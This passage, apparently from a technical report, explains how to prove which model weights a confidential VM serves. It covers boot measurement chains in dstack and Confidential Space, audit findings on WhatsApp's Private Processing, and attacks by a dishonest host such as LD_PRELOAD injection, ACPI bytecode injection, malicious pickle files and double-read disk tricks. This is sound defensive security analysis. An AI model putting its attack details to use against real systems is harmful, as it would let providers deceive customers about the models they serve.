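The simplest way is to put the agent in the initial file system. An earlier stage has already hashed all of it, including the agent and any libraries packed with it, and the kernel unpacks the files into protected memory. Choosing a reference value is difficult because ordinary Linux distributions often build the initial file system on each machine, so its digest varies. According to a 2024 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, a trusted party, such as the maker of the operating system, has to build and sign the initial file system before its measurement is of much use to a verifier. Vendors can combine the initial file system with the kernel and command line in a single file, called a unified kernel image.

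Another way is to put the agent on the root disk, the main disk of the operating system, and protect that disk with dm-verity. The disk's root hash goes on the kernel command line, which an earlier stage measures. The initial file system reads the hash and uses it to open the disk, so the measured hash covers the agent. This works only if the initial file system uses the hash. A provider who could substitute an unmeasured initial file system could leave the correct hash on the command line and open a different disk, so the verifier has to check both the command line and the initial file system.

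The third way is to run the agent in a container. A launcher, which is part of a measured disk or initial file system, downloads the container image and records its digest before starting the container. The launcher measures the agent just as the agent measures the weights, so the record has to cover the launcher too.

Boot measurements of a system don't automatically cover an agent running in a container on it. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* notes that Confidential Containers, a widely used open-source system, attests the guest's kernel, initial file system and root disk but does not measure the contents of container images. An agent in a container on such a system would need some further measurement.

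### dstack's boot chain

dstack protects its system software with dm-verity and runs applications in containers. Suppose that the provider packages its agent and inference server as containers and runs them on dstack. The start-up goes like this:

1. The host starts QEMU with the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the root disk and a command line that includes the disk's root hash.
2. The TDX module measures the firmware into MRTD, and the boot stages fill RTMR0 to RTMR2.
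3. The initial file system opens the root disk with dm-verity.
4. A setup program on the root disk copies a file called app-compose.json from a folder that the host shares with the guest. This text file lists the containers to run, along with their settings and an optional script to run first.
5. The setup program hashes the file with SHA-256. The result is the compose-hash. The program extends RTMR3 by events for the application's ID, the compose-hash and the ID of this particular guest.
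6. The setup program requests the application's secret keys and unlocks an encrypted data disk.
7. The optional script runs, and then Docker, the container software, downloads any missing images and starts the containers.
8. The agent hashes the weights and, through a dstack service inside the guest, extends RTMR3 by the result.

The setup program records the compose-hash before it requests any keys, so a key service can withhold the keys from a guest with the wrong configuration. But the compose-hash is the digest of the configuration text, which names the agent's container image but doesn't contain it. If the text names the image by its SHA-256 digest, Docker will accept only that image. If the text uses a tag such as "latest", whoever controls the image registry (the server that stores the images) decides which program the guest runs.

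### What the dstack audit found

Two zkSecurity consultants examined dstack from 26 May to 13 June 2025. Several of their findings concern this chain.

The most serious problem, rated high severity, was in the firmware, the first link in the chain. dstack used a firmware build whose documentation lists the hypervisor as a trusted component. The TDX module measured this firmware correctly, and a verifier would have recognised its digest, but the build was not designed to withstand a hostile host. The developers switched to one that was.

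The consultants also found that dstack did not require images to be named by digest, and rated this a medium-severity issue. An attacker with access to the registry could replace the image behind a tag, and the guest would run the new image with an unchanged compose-hash. The consultants recommended measuring the image digests directly or, as a quicker fix, rejecting any image named without one. The developers agreed to make digests mandatory in the documentation and the official examples. The audit records no change that would make the guest enforce the requirement.

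This leaves the check to the verifier, and Phala's guide for verifiers makes it easy to miss. The guide says the compose-hash proves which Docker images are running, but this is true only if the file names them by digest. The instructions to check for digests and replay the event log come later, under "advanced verification". A customer who follows only the basic steps takes the compose-hash from a log without comparing that log with the register, so a dishonest provider could supply a false log. The advanced checks are essential when a provider uses dstack to prove which model it serves.

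Another medium-severity finding was that the production image included qemu-guest-agent, a program that lets a host read and write files in the guest and run commands there. A host could have used it to replace the measuring agent after boot, but only after attaching a particular virtual device. Attaching the device at launch would have changed the measurements, and the consultants found that attaching it later failed because the virtual machine had no suitable slot. They called this barrier brittle, and the developers removed the program. A measurement is "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it, so all the boot digests could have been correct while the program was in the image.

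The optional start-up script runs with full administrator rights, so a malicious script could replace any program in the guest. The compose-hash covers the script, but the key service in dstack's test setup never checked that hash, so it would have given a guest with a malicious script the same keys as before. The developers extended the documentation to cover this case. A customer who checks the compose-hash would still notice the altered script. The consultants also reported two configuration files that dstack left out of RTMR3, and the developers explained why measuring them was unnecessary.

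Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) describes flaws that an outside researcher, Rahul Saxena, reported in the software that checks dstack's evidence. One flaw again involved the word "verified". A result named "event_log_verified" meant that the digests in the log replayed to the right register value, but a user could take it to mean that somebody had checked what the digests stood for. Phala clarified the documentation and said it would remove the logs for RTMR0 to RTMR2 from an upcoming release.

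### The launcher in Google's Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space lets organisations process shared data on a machine whose operator they don't trust. It comes close to what the measuring agent needs, because its launcher records the container image itself, not just text that names it.

The launcher sits on a read-only disk partition that dm-verity protects. The system disk's dm-verity root hash is on the kernel command line, which the boot stages measure. The launcher reads its settings from Google's metadata server, where the operator can change them. It then downloads the container image, measures the image and its configuration into a PCR (number 13, according to Google's register list) and starts the container. An operator can point the launcher at a different image, but the attestation log will show the change.

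A verification service replays the log and issues a signed token. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the token lists the container image's digest and the image's location separately, along with the command and environment variables the launcher used to start the container. If the image behind a tag changes, the digest in the token changes too, even though the location stays the same.

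The launcher starts only one container, so the provider in the running example would have to put the agent and the inference server in the same image. One digest would then cover both, but the weights would arrive later and the agent would still have to record them.

The downloaded image is on a writable partition, so measuring it once would not be enough if the host could change it afterwards. The launcher's system encrypts this partition and protects its integrity with a key that lasts only until the next boot. Google acknowledges one remaining attack, in which the host restores an earlier encrypted version of part of the disk, but considers it very complex in practice.

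Google says its own security review found no gaps in the boot measurements. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, tested the TDX version for Google on behalf of the security company NCC Group. They found no major vulnerabilities but reported several low-severity weaknesses in the hardening of the kernel and other programs.

Pey and colleagues also described a mistake a customer could make. Confidential Space has a production image and a debug image, and the debug image allows remote logins. The same container has the same digest on both. If an access policy checks the container's digest but not the image it runs on, an operator could run the genuine container on the debug image and log in. In the AI example, the operator could then replace the measuring agent while the token still showed the correct container. Google's documentation describes the field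 that distinguishes the two images, but the researchers suspected that readers might not see how important it is to check that field.

### Where coverage of the agent's code breaks

On an honest machine, MRTD and the boot registers have their expected values, and the agent extends RTMR[3] with w_A. To serve model B in place of model A, the provider needs to run its dishonest agent, which supplies the same w_A, without changing any other value that the verifier checks. If the chain has gaps, the provider can do this in at least four ways.

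A provider can sometimes replace an agent stored on a writable disk without the verifier detecting it. Suppose dm-verity protects the operating system, but the agent is on a second disk without that protection. The provider stops the guest, overwrites the agent and starts the guest again. No earlier stage hashes the agent's file, so the verifier still sees the expected MRTD and boot registers and the correct final value in RTMR[3].

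If the agent were on the dm-verity disk, the provider could not run a dishonest one undetected. If it built a new disk with the dishonest agent and put the new root hash on the command line, RTMR[2] would change under Google's allocation. If it kept the old hash and altered the disk, the kernel's reads of the altered blocks would fail, and the dishonest agent could not start.

The provider can also exploit a container named by tag. Write c for the digest of the event that records the container configuration, and leave out the other entries for simplicity. The honest machine ends with

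RTMR[3] = SHA-384(SHA-384(R₀ ‖ c) ‖ w_A)

The provider uploads an image containing the dishonest agent under the old tag and starts a new guest. The configuration text is the same, so c is the same, and the dishonest agent supplies w_A. The verifier replays the log successfully and gets the same values as before. If the text had named the image by digest, the provider would have had to edit the text, and the verifier would have found a different value in place of c. A launcher that records the image's own digest would put the new digest in the log even if the text used a tag.

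Libraries outside the measured image create a less obvious gap. An agent usually calls a shared library to compute SHA-384, and if it is written in Python, it may load packages that a start-up script downloaded from the internet. The provider can leave the agent's file unchanged and replace the library with one that returns w_A for every input. The log then contains the correct digest of the agent followed by w_A.

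The kernel's IMA could record the substituted library if its policy covers libraries. However, Edgeless Systems marks IMA's register as not reproducible, so a verifier can't compare it with one expected value and has to examine the log entry by entry. It is easier to build the agent as a single file with its libraries included, or to measure the whole disk or container image that holds them.

The last case is an update after boot. The guest starts with the genuine agent, but on day 30 an update program installs a new version. When the provider then loads an adapter, the new agent records a false digest for it. The boot measurements in a fresh quote still describe the old agent, so the verifier can't tell that a different program supplied the adapter's digest. Even if the new agent records digests correctly, the verifier will be judging it by the old agent's source code.

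A measured update program could make the change visible by extending RTMR[3] with the new agent's digest before starting the agent. The verifier would then find that entry in the log ahead of the adapter's digest. Confidential Space avoids most of the problem by running a single container and then shutting down, so a new version requires a new start and a new measurement. With dstack, an operator can update an application by restarting the guest with a new app-compose.json. This changes the compose-hash but not the application's ID, so a verifier who checks only the ID will not notice that the agent has changed.

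## Unmeasured inputs that change what a measured agent does

A provider can close every gap in the boot chain and still get a false digest from a genuine agent. Suppose the agent reads which file to hash from a setting called MODEL_NAME, and the inference server has its own setting. The provider sets the agent's to "model-a" and the server's to "model-b". The agent hashes model A's file and extends RTMR[3] with w_A, but the server loads model B. The agent's code is unchanged, so MRTD and the boot registers have their expected values.

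The digest r that the agent reports depends on more than its code. Write c for the guest's code, m for the inputs that the boot chain measured, u for the inputs that nobody measured, and F for the weight file that the server loads. Then

r = P(c, m, u, F)

where P stands for whatever the software does with them. The verifier knows c and m from the boot record and wants r to equal SHA-384(F). But the host chooses u, so the equality has to hold for every u that the host could supply. The guest's designer can measure u, which makes it part of m and lets the verifier compare it with a reference value. Alternatively, measured code can validate u by rejecting every value outside some permitted set V, and then the equality has to hold only for values in V.

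Rowe's theorem doesn't apply when an input is unmeasured. The input is part of the context the agent needs, so it belongs in D¹(weights) along with the agent and the kernel. The theorem requires every object in that set to have been measured earlier, and the input wasn't.

### The audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Much of the public evidence on this problem comes from WhatsApp's Private Processing service, which summarises messages with a language model. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't normally read them. The model needs the plain text, so Meta runs it in confidential VMs on AMD SEV-SNP machines with NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. Before the launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for ways Meta's own engineers could defeat the protection. Such an engineer controls the host, like the dishonest provider in the running example.

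*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues from that audit, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. Several of the issues concern the verifier's side, such as the freshness of reports, firmware patch levels and whether outsiders can rebuild the guest's image. Three others (TOB-WAPI-13, 15 and 17) concern inputs that could change what correctly measured software did. A second security company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the same service in the first half of 2025. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 findings, some of which overlap with the first audit's.

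### Environment variables and configuration files

An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts. WhatsApp's guests got some of their environment variables from the host. During start-up, each guest copied a fixed list of files into its own file system from a disk image that the host supplied. One of these files set the environment variables for a start-up service that ran with full administrator rights.

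Most environment variables are harmless, but a few change how Linux starts a program. One of them, LD_PRELOAD, names a library to load before all others, and that library's functions override any others with the same names. Anyone who could edit the file on the host could therefore run their own code inside the guest. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw, TOB-WAPI-13, as high severity.

The attestation stayed valid because nothing had measured the host's disk image. The launch measurement covered the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the command line, and dm-verity protected the root disk. However, Bakos Lang and colleagues found a writable layer over that entire disk, and dm-verity does not check the files that the guest puts there. The hardware would have signed a report with the correct launch measurement for a guest running an attacker's library.

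In the running example, such a library could make the agent report w_A for every file, like the substituted library in the previous section. Measuring the whole image would have exposed that substitution, but it would not be enough here, because the host's file adds a library to a complete and correctly measured image.

Bakos Lang and colleagues examined the same file but rated the problem as low. They considered changes to its existing values, such as network addresses and port numbers, whereas the Trail of Bits team considered the effect of adding a variable. Trail of Bits' higher rating seems right because the guest passes the file on unchecked, so the danger depends on everything the file could contain.

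NCC Group recommended making the guest's complete configuration verifiable through attestation. Meta chose to validate the settings instead, because they describe its internal network and may change quickly. The guest now accepts only variable names on a fixed list. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Restricting the types of characters matters because one start-up service put a value from the file into a shell command, where punctuation can change the command's meaning. Other start-up services that use the variables must wait until the check has finished.

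Trail of Bits' later summary, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, adds that the guest checks explicitly for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. If the guest does accept only listed names, this check is redundant but harmless.

### Device tables that contain programs

On PCs and most virtual machines, the operating system gets a description of its hardware from tables in a format called ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface). Some tables contain small programs, written in a bytecode called AML, that the kernel runs to set up and control devices. These programs can read and write memory, because software controls many devices by writing to particular addresses.

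The host supplies a virtual machine's ACPI tables, which can contain programs that the guest's kernel will run. A malicious host can therefore run its own program inside a confidential VM. Memory encryption does not stop the program, because its reads and writes come from inside the guest.

Hess and colleagues tested this on Meta's system and reported it as TOB-WAPI-17, also of high severity. They added a table for a nonexistent device, with a start-up routine that wrote a marker value to a chosen memory address, and then confirmed from inside the guest that the marker was there. The launch measurement did not change, because QEMU delivers the tables separately from the initial memory that the security processor hashes.

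An attacker who can write to the kernel's memory can corrupt a correctly measured kernel so that it gives the agent and the loader different files, as discussed earlier. Every digest in the boot record would still be correct.

The weakness also affected systems other than Meta's. A team including University of Tokyo researchers had presented the attack at Black Hat Europe in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024). Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues then demonstrated it against both Linux and Windows guests in *BadAML* (2025). Earlier attacks had relied on a particular processor or operating system, but this one uses an interface that nearly all of them support. It also affected at least one product on sale, Edgeless Systems' confidential-computing product Contrast. Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry, *PT-2026-29914* (2026), gives it a severity score of 8.4 out of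 10 for Contrast.

Meta responded by measuring the tables. It adopted new start-up firmware, adapted from the open-source Project Oak, and included the tables' expected digest in the launch measurement. When the guest starts, the firmware hashes the tables it receives and compares the result with that digest. Measured direct boot checks the kernel in the same way. NCC Group's review also covered the new firmware and listed no findings about ACPI.

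The digest of the tables is now public, but an outside reviewer cannot tell from it what program a table contains. Meta keeps the tables and the QEMU command that generated them, and Hess and colleagues recommended publishing both.

A TDX guest may already have some protection, because on Google's machines an altered table should change RTMR[0], the register that covers the host's description of the hardware. But the register's value varies between machine types, and a verifier who doesn't check it for that reason loses the protection.

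### Model files that contain code

A file of weights should contain only numbers, but for years many models came as pickle files. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects as instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call arbitrary functions, so opening a pickle file can run any code its author put there.

WhatsApp's guests loaded their weights from pickle files with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. They did not use its restricted mode, weights_only, which limits what such a file can do. Hess and colleagues reported this as TOB-WAPI-15. They rated it informational, their lowest level, and judged it hard to exploit.

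In this case Meta did submit digests of the files to a public log that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs and monitors. But the measurements did not reveal that the files could act as programs. The launch measurement covered the software that Meta regarded as code, and the hidden instructions would have arrived later in a file that Meta regarded as data. The attestation would have stayed valid because the launch measurement was correct and the file's digest was in the log. Only reviewers who had signed a confidentiality agreement could inspect the weights, and they might well have missed the instructions. Attackers have shown that they can disguise code in model files and make it run only under certain conditions.

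A measuring agent has the same weakness. Suppose the provider publishes model A as a pickle file with hidden code that replaces the weights in memory with model B's. The agent hashes the file correctly and records w_A, which the customer finds matches the published digest. The server loads the same bytes that the agent hashed, but then answers with model B. The code could also stay in memory and interfere when the agent measures an adapter on day 30.

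If the code were only in an altered copy of the file, the digest would differ from w_A and the verifier would reject it. This works only if the agent extends the register before the server opens the file, because the hidden code could tamper with the record after that.

Meta resolved the issue by moving to vLLM, an open-source inference server that, according to Hess and colleagues, does not load models from pickle files. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that the weights are now in safetensors, a format designed to hold data without code. A provider who copies this fix should confirm that its version of vLLM, as configured, refuses pickle files, because the protection depends on what the loader accepts.

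Even when a file format contains no code, the software that reads it can still have a bug. NCC Group found that many libraries on the guests running the model lacked common compiler protections against memory errors, which would have made any such bug easier to exploit. Meta accepted the remaining risk after the move to vLLM, and it runs the server in a container to limit the damage.

### File names as an unmeasured input

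The names of model files can also matter. A large model usually comes as a directory of several files, and the program that loads it uses each file's name to decide what the file is for. Meta's digest for such a directory did not include the names. Meta hashed the contents of each file, listed the hashes in alphabetical order of file name, and hashed the list.

Hess and colleagues illustrate the problem with a directory that contains two prompts, L for summarising long conversations and S for short ones. Its digest is

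D = SHA-256(SHA-256(L) ‖ SHA-256(S))

An engineer could rename L to something the program ignores and give L's old name to S. As long as L still came first alphabetically, D would stay the same, but the program would now use S for long conversations. The same kind of renaming could make the guest load, as its model, a spare file that no reviewer had examined closely.

This issue, TOB-WAPI-19, remained unresolved. Meta replied that its design and checks prevent these files from running unmeasured code, and that code review and access controls make the attack less feasible. The reply doesn't address swapping one harmless file for another, which is what a customer worries about when a provider advertises model A.

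The auditors recommended packing the directory into a single archive that preserves the file names, and hashing the archive. They also suggested including a label for the file's purpose, which the guest would check before using the file. A measuring agent that handles several weight files should do the same, or at least hash each file's name along with its contents.

### The cost of measuring an input

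Meta could measure the device tables because it generates them itself. It validated the environment variables instead, because they contain network details that may change at short notice. Somebody has to keep a list of acceptable values for each measured input, and that list can grow quickly.

On an AMD machine, everything measured at launch goes into one value, so each combination of inputs produces a different value. A provider with three versions of its guest image, four sizes of machine and five versions of the device tables has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 acceptable launch measurements. If it also measured a configuration file with 1,000 variants, there could be as many as 60,000.

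An event log avoids this multiplication because the verifier can check each entry separately. The lists would then contain 3 + 4 + 5 + 1,000 = 1,012 digests. But a verifier that uses separate lists accepts all 60,000 combinations, including some that nobody has tested, such as an old image with new tables.

A list is useful only if its author can tell good values from bad ones. In their slides, Takekoshi and colleagues ask who would audit ACPI tables that come from an untrusted cloud, and how. A provider that rents machines may have to ask the cloud company for the reference value, even though it is trying not to trust that company. Similarly, a customer can't judge whether an address inside Meta's network is correct.

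Measuring works better than validation for settings that rarely change and that a customer can understand. For example, Confidential Space lists a container's environment variables in the attestation token, and dstack hashes the text of its configuration file. MODEL_NAME also belongs in this group. Checking the form of its value can't protect it, since "model-a" and "model-b" would both pass Meta's character filter. The verifier needs to receive the value, or the agent and the server need to read it from the same measured file.

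### The limits of validation

Validation helps because the filter is part of the guest's measured code. The verifier can tell from the launch measurement which filter ran, and changing the filtered values doesn't change that measurement. But the filter has to catch every harmful value, and Meta's rules permit more than 10⁹⁰ different values for each variable.

The rules for environment variables are fairly safe because they list what is allowed. A filter that blocked only LD_PRELOAD would miss other variables that affect how programs load libraries, including any that a later version of Linux might introduce. But the rules check only the form of a value, so a false network address passes if its characters are allowed. It is harmless only if the program authenticates whatever it reaches there.

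A filter can also fail because another program reads the input differently. The WhatsApp guest copied only files whose names matched an approved list, which included a pattern. The matching script treated each file name as a single item, but the copying tool read one name per line. If a matching name contained a line break, the tool read it as two names, one of which nobody had approved. Hess and colleagues rated this informational because, at the time, the extra file could be copied only to places where it did no immediate harm. Meta changed how the script separates names and removed the patterns.

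In another case, the guest checked that its model files and prompts matched the digests in the public log. When the auditors altered one of these files, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. The start-up settings put the check before the service but did not require the check to succeed. Meta corrected this, and a test confirmed that a failed check now stops the service.

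The designer also has to find every route by which the host can send data to the guest. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the guest automatically activated any network card the host offered, which could have let private data out. Meta responded with rules that block network devices whose names begin with "eth". Trail of Bits found a similar problem with input/output ports, an older channel between software and devices, and Meta made the kernel refuse every port not on a list of permitted ones. This second kind of rule is stronger because it also covers devices that nobody thought of. Hess and colleagues searched for further routes with a tool that finds places in the kernel's source code where it reads data from the host. The tool found, among other things, a driver for a network switch that the guest did not appear to need.

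Takekoshi and colleagues propose running ACPI bytecode in a sandbox that controls which memory it can reach. A confidential VM marks each page of memory as encrypted or unencrypted. The guest keeps its code and data in encrypted pages and uses unencrypted ones to communicate with devices. The sandbox denies the bytecode access to encrypted pages. A malicious program can then reach only memory that the host could already read and write, so the host gains nothing by sending one. This defence doesn't need a list of good tables or a way to recognise bad ones.

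Takekoshi and colleagues built versions of the sandbox for Linux and Windows, each with fewer than 400 lines of new C code. They tested them on 18 combinations of cloud provider, operating system and processor, across Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle and both SEV-SNP and TDX. The sandbox stopped the attacks, and the legitimate bytecode never tried to use encrypted memory. Each memory access by the bytecode took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but they consider this negligible because such accesses are few and occur mostly at start-up. In 2026, Bertrand Foing proposed a 134-line patch to add a similar restriction to the standard Linux kernel.

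The sandbox protects memory, but a host could still describe devices falsely in the tables. It also applies only to AML, so each of the other inputs needs its own check. Trail of Bits concluded that negative testing (deliberately supplying bad inputs) could have caught many of the problems it found. The developer of a measuring agent could alter the host-supplied files and tables one at a time and confirm that the agent either records the correct digest of the loaded weights or refuses to start the server.

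## Making sure the bytes hashed are the bytes loaded

The host supplies the disk and can return different data on each read, so the server can load bytes that the agent never hashed, even if measurements cover every program and setting that affects the agent. The guest therefore has to hash and load a single copy that the host can't change, and do so in the right order.

### Measure before use

The procedure has five steps:

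1. Copy the file from the disk into protected memory.
2. Hash that copy to get its digest, w.
3. Extend the register by w and add w to the event log.
4. Confirm that the extend succeeded.
5. Load the model from the same copy.

Without the first step, the agent and the server each read the disk separately. The copy must also be in encrypted memory before the agent hashes it, because a confidential VM exchanges data with its disk through unencrypted memory, which the host can rewrite at any moment. *OSLO* (Kauer, 2007), a paper about a boot loader for ordinary PCs, describes a similar problem. If a file was in a device's own memory, the device could change it between hashing and execution, so the boot loader's hashes were reliable only for files in main memory.

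Skipping the fourth step is dangerous when a guest changes models. Suppose the register holds w_A and the provider switches to model B. A driver error makes the extend fail, but the agent ignores the error and adds nothing to the log. The server then loads B, although the register and the log still match and both end with w_A. To prevent this, the agent can compute SHA-384(R_old ‖ w) itself, compare it with the register's new value and refuse to load the file if they differ.

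The first version of IMA, Linux's file-hashing feature, responded to errors more drastically. *Measurement Bypass-Protection* (Sailer, 2004) explains that after any measurement error or suspected bypass, the kernel extended a TPM register with a random value, then deleted the value without logging it. No replay of the log could then match the register until the machine restarted. An agent could do the same if it found that it had recorded a file incorrectly.

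### Why the extend comes first

Loading a file can run hostile code, either because the file is a pickle or because its contents exploit a bug in the loader. Call such a file F. If the agent extends first, the register holds R₁ = SHA-384(R₀ ‖ w_F) before the code starts. The code may then take over the guest and extend the register by w_A, which gives

SHA-384(R₁ ‖ w_A) = SHA-384(SHA-384(R₀ ‖ w_F) ‖ w_A)

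A log that replays to this value must list w_F before w_A, and a verifier who doesn't recognise w_F will reject the machine. If the server loads F first, F's code starts while the register still holds R₀. That code can stop the agent and extend the register by w_A, so the register ends at SHA-384(R₀ ‖ w_A), as on an honest machine.

The early entry exposes F, but it doesn't protect later entries, because hostile code that controls the guest can supply any digest. A verifier should therefore read the log in order and distrust everything after the first entry it doesn't recognise. This is strict, since the unknown file may have been a harmless adapter, but the verifier can't tell that from the digest.

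The argument also assumes that nobody can reset the register. Kauer lists this as one of three conditions for a trustworthy chain of hashes. The other two are that the first measuring code is trustworthy and can't be replaced, and that no code runs until an earlier stage has hashed it. Some TPMs failed the reset condition. Setting one bit in a control register reset an early chip without restarting the computer, and grounding a pin reset later ones. Hostile code on such a machine could have erased w_F. The TDX module maintains a TDX guest's run-time registers, so there is no separate chip whose pin an attacker could ground.

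Extending first means that the log can list a model that never ran, because the load may fail after the agent has recorded the digest. An entry therefore shows only that the guest was about to load the file.

### Reading the file twice

Kauer found the double-read mistake in a version of GRUB that IBM Japan had modified, which was one of the three publicly available boot loaders with TPM support. The loader read each kernel file twice, once to unpack it and once to hash it. GRUB unpacks a kernel while loading it, so a separate read was the easiest way to add measurement. An attacker with access to the disk or the network could supply a malicious kernel for the first read and the genuine one for the second. Kauer's own earlier experiment with GRUB had the same flaw. Another loader, from Dartmouth College, hashed only the last part of the kernel file, although the first part also ran.

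The same mistake is easy to make with a separate measuring agent, because the simplest design leaves the inference server unchanged and lets it open the file itself. Tinfoil, a company that serves models from confidential VMs, raises a similar objection to signed model files in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026). It points out that a malicious hypervisor can change the disk after the guest has checked the signature.

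The guest's memory offers some accidental protection. Linux keeps recently read file data in spare memory, called the page cache, so the server may receive the same bytes that the agent hashed. But if the guest has 64 GB of memory and the weight file is 140 GB, the cache can't hold the whole file. At least

140 GB − 64 GB = 76 GB

must come from the host a second time. That is 54% of the model.

The real figure is likely to be higher, because the kernel and other programs also need memory and because of the order in which the file is read. If the cache discards its oldest data first, it holds the last 64 GB of the file when the agent finishes. The server then starts from the beginning, which is no longer in the cache, and each block it reads pushes out a later block that it hasn't reached yet, so it ends up reading all 140 GB from the host. A guest with more memory is safer, but the kernel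 can still discard cached data whenever other programs need the space.

### The attack on Linux's measurement system

Bohling, Mueller and colleagues built a double-read attack against IMA in *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2020). They modified the QEMU function that reads a virtual disk so that it returned the genuine program on the first read and an altered one afterwards. The guest had 512 MiB of memory and ran Ubuntu 20.04, with IMA set to block any program whose hash did not match its signed value. When the researchers altered the program on a normal disk, IMA blocked it.

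With the malicious disk, the result depended on whether the program stayed in memory. A 1 MiB program ran unaltered because the guest read it from the cache. With a 768 MiB program, the attack changed 201,202 of 201,216 memory pages, and IMA detected nothing. A perfect cache would have kept about two-thirds of that program in memory, but the guest re-read almost all of it from the disk.

The researchers then tested smaller programs that waited for two minutes while another program used up memory. When the other program took 1 MiB, the attack changed none of a 64 MiB program. At 256 MiB, the attack changed about 64% of it, and at 384 MiB it changed nearly everything, even in a 1 MiB program.

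In a final test, they ran a 1 MiB program, emptied the cache by hand and ran the program again. IMA had already measured the file and detected no change, so it didn't hash the file again, and the guest ran the altered version.

The attacker has to tell the reads apart, which is not always easy because Linux sometimes read the target area while mounting the disk. When it did, the program started on the third read instead of the second. A host that watches the guest's disk activity could probably account for the extra read.

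Bohling and colleagues acknowledge that IMA's original design did not cover malicious disks, but argue that attackers can tamper with disk firmware. Morris (2018), in a discussion among kernel developers, understood IMA's purpose as detecting changes made while a machine is off. But the usual threat model for a confidential VM includes a malicious disk, and the researchers' entire attack was a change of about 30 lines to QEMU.

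They suggest hashing files in blocks and checking each block whenever the kernel reads it, as dm-verity does. Recording a TPM entry for every 4 KB block would be too slow, so they suggest larger blocks, such as 4 MiB. They also recommend encrypting the disk in a way that detects changes. This protects against a host that lacks the key, but the provider in the running example may be the one who encrypted the disk, in which case it could prepare valid encrypted copies of both models.

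### Whether later kernels closed the gap

Later versions of Linux offer a fix but don't apply it by default, which matters to a provider considering IMA as the measuring agent. IMA's built-in tcb policy hashes every file that a program with administrator rights opens for reading, which would include weights if the server runs with those rights. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes a version of IMA that extends a TDX run-time register instead of a TPM register. This version otherwise works as before, so the double-read problem remains.

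IMA currently skips files it has already measured by default, according to Debian's *ima_main.c*, the main IMA source file from Linux 6.19.6. It measures a file again only if the kernel has noticed a change or can't detect changes on that type of file system. Neither exception applies when a host alters blocks underneath an ordinary file system.

FUSE, which lets an ordinary program act as a file system, has the same weakness. Zohar (2018) warned in *fuse: define the filesystem as untrusted* that the data IMA reads for a signature check could differ completely from what a program reads later. The same is true of a disk that a hostile host supplies.

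IMA has some protection against changes from inside the guest. Sailer's version invalidated the record if a program asked to write to a file that another program had measured and still held open. The current code also records a violation in this situation. These checks cover only writes that pass through the guest's kernel, so they don't detect changes the host makes directly to the disk.

Linux 5.19 added the optional fix of letting IMA record digests from fs-verity, a relative of dm-verity that protects individual files, according to Torvalds in *Merge tag 'integrity-v5.19'*. The kernel keeps a tree of hashes for the file and checks each part every time it reads that part from disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page states that this prevents malicious disk firmware from changing a file undetected while the system runs. The operator has to turn on fs-verity for the weight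 file and select it in IMA's policy. The verifier also needs a different reference value, because an fs-verity digest is not the plain hash of the file.

For a few kinds of file, the kernel already works from a single copy. Zohar (2022) notes that it sometimes reads an entire file into memory and then passes it to IMA for checking. In those cases, IMA hashes the same data that the kernel uses.

### Memory-mapped weight files

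Many loaders map a weight file instead of reading it into their own memory. The kernel makes the file appear in the program's memory but fetches each page from the disk only when the program first uses it. If memory runs short, the kernel can drop an unmodified page and fetch it again later. Bohling and colleagues explain that the kernel fetches such a page from the original file, not from swap space. The host can therefore alter the page before it is fetched again, even if the agent and the server share one mapping.

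The danger ends when loading finishes if the server copies the weights to a graphics processor and never reads the mapping again. But if the model runs on the main processor directly from the mapping, the danger lasts as long as the server runs. The host could replace part of the model days after the agent recorded a correct digest.

The guest can lock the pages that hold the weights in memory before hashing them, or it can copy the file into an in-memory file system, hash it there and let an unmodified server map that copy. If it uses the copy, the guest must also switch off swapping to the host's disk or protect the swap space, because the kernel may swap out parts of an in-memory file. A "private" mapping isn't enough, because Linux copies a page only when the program writes to it, and an inference server rarely writes to its weights.

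IMA would not detect the mapping itself, because its check on mapped files covers only executable mappings, and a server normally maps weights for reading. IMA can still hash the file when the server opens it, but that hash doesn't cover pages that the kernel fetches again later.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to read the whole file once into protected memory. This needs 140 GB for the weights alone, or 280 GB if the server then makes its own copy in the guest. The guest has only 64 GB, so it can't do this.

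The table compares this with several alternatives. As in the running example, the guest reads and hashes 1 GB a second. The times leave out the transfer to the graphics processor.

| Method | Memory for weights in the guest | Time | Is the digest in the register before loading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash from disk, then read again (unsafe) | A small buffer | 216 to 280 s | Yes, but the server may load other bytes |
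| One read into protected memory | 140 GB | 140 s | Yes |
| Hash while streaming to the loader | A small buffer | 140 s | No |
| Hash and load 28 shards of 5 GB each | 5 GB | 140 s | Yes, for each shard |
| Two reads with saved block digests | About 6 MB | 280 s | Yes |

Streaming uses the least memory without needing a second read. The agent reads a piece of the file into protected memory, hashes it and passes the same piece to the loader. Kauer describes this approach in TrustedGRUB, a boot loader that hashed data inside its read function before returning it to the caller. TrustedGRUB extended the TPM after loading a kernel, which was early enough because a kernel does nothing until the boot loader starts it.

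A weight loader usually has to parse a header to learn which numbers belong to which part of the model. If it does this while the data is still arriving, a malicious header could exploit a bug before the agent has a complete digest to record. Streaming is therefore safest if the loader only stores the bytes until the extend has succeeded. The server must not answer requests before then either.

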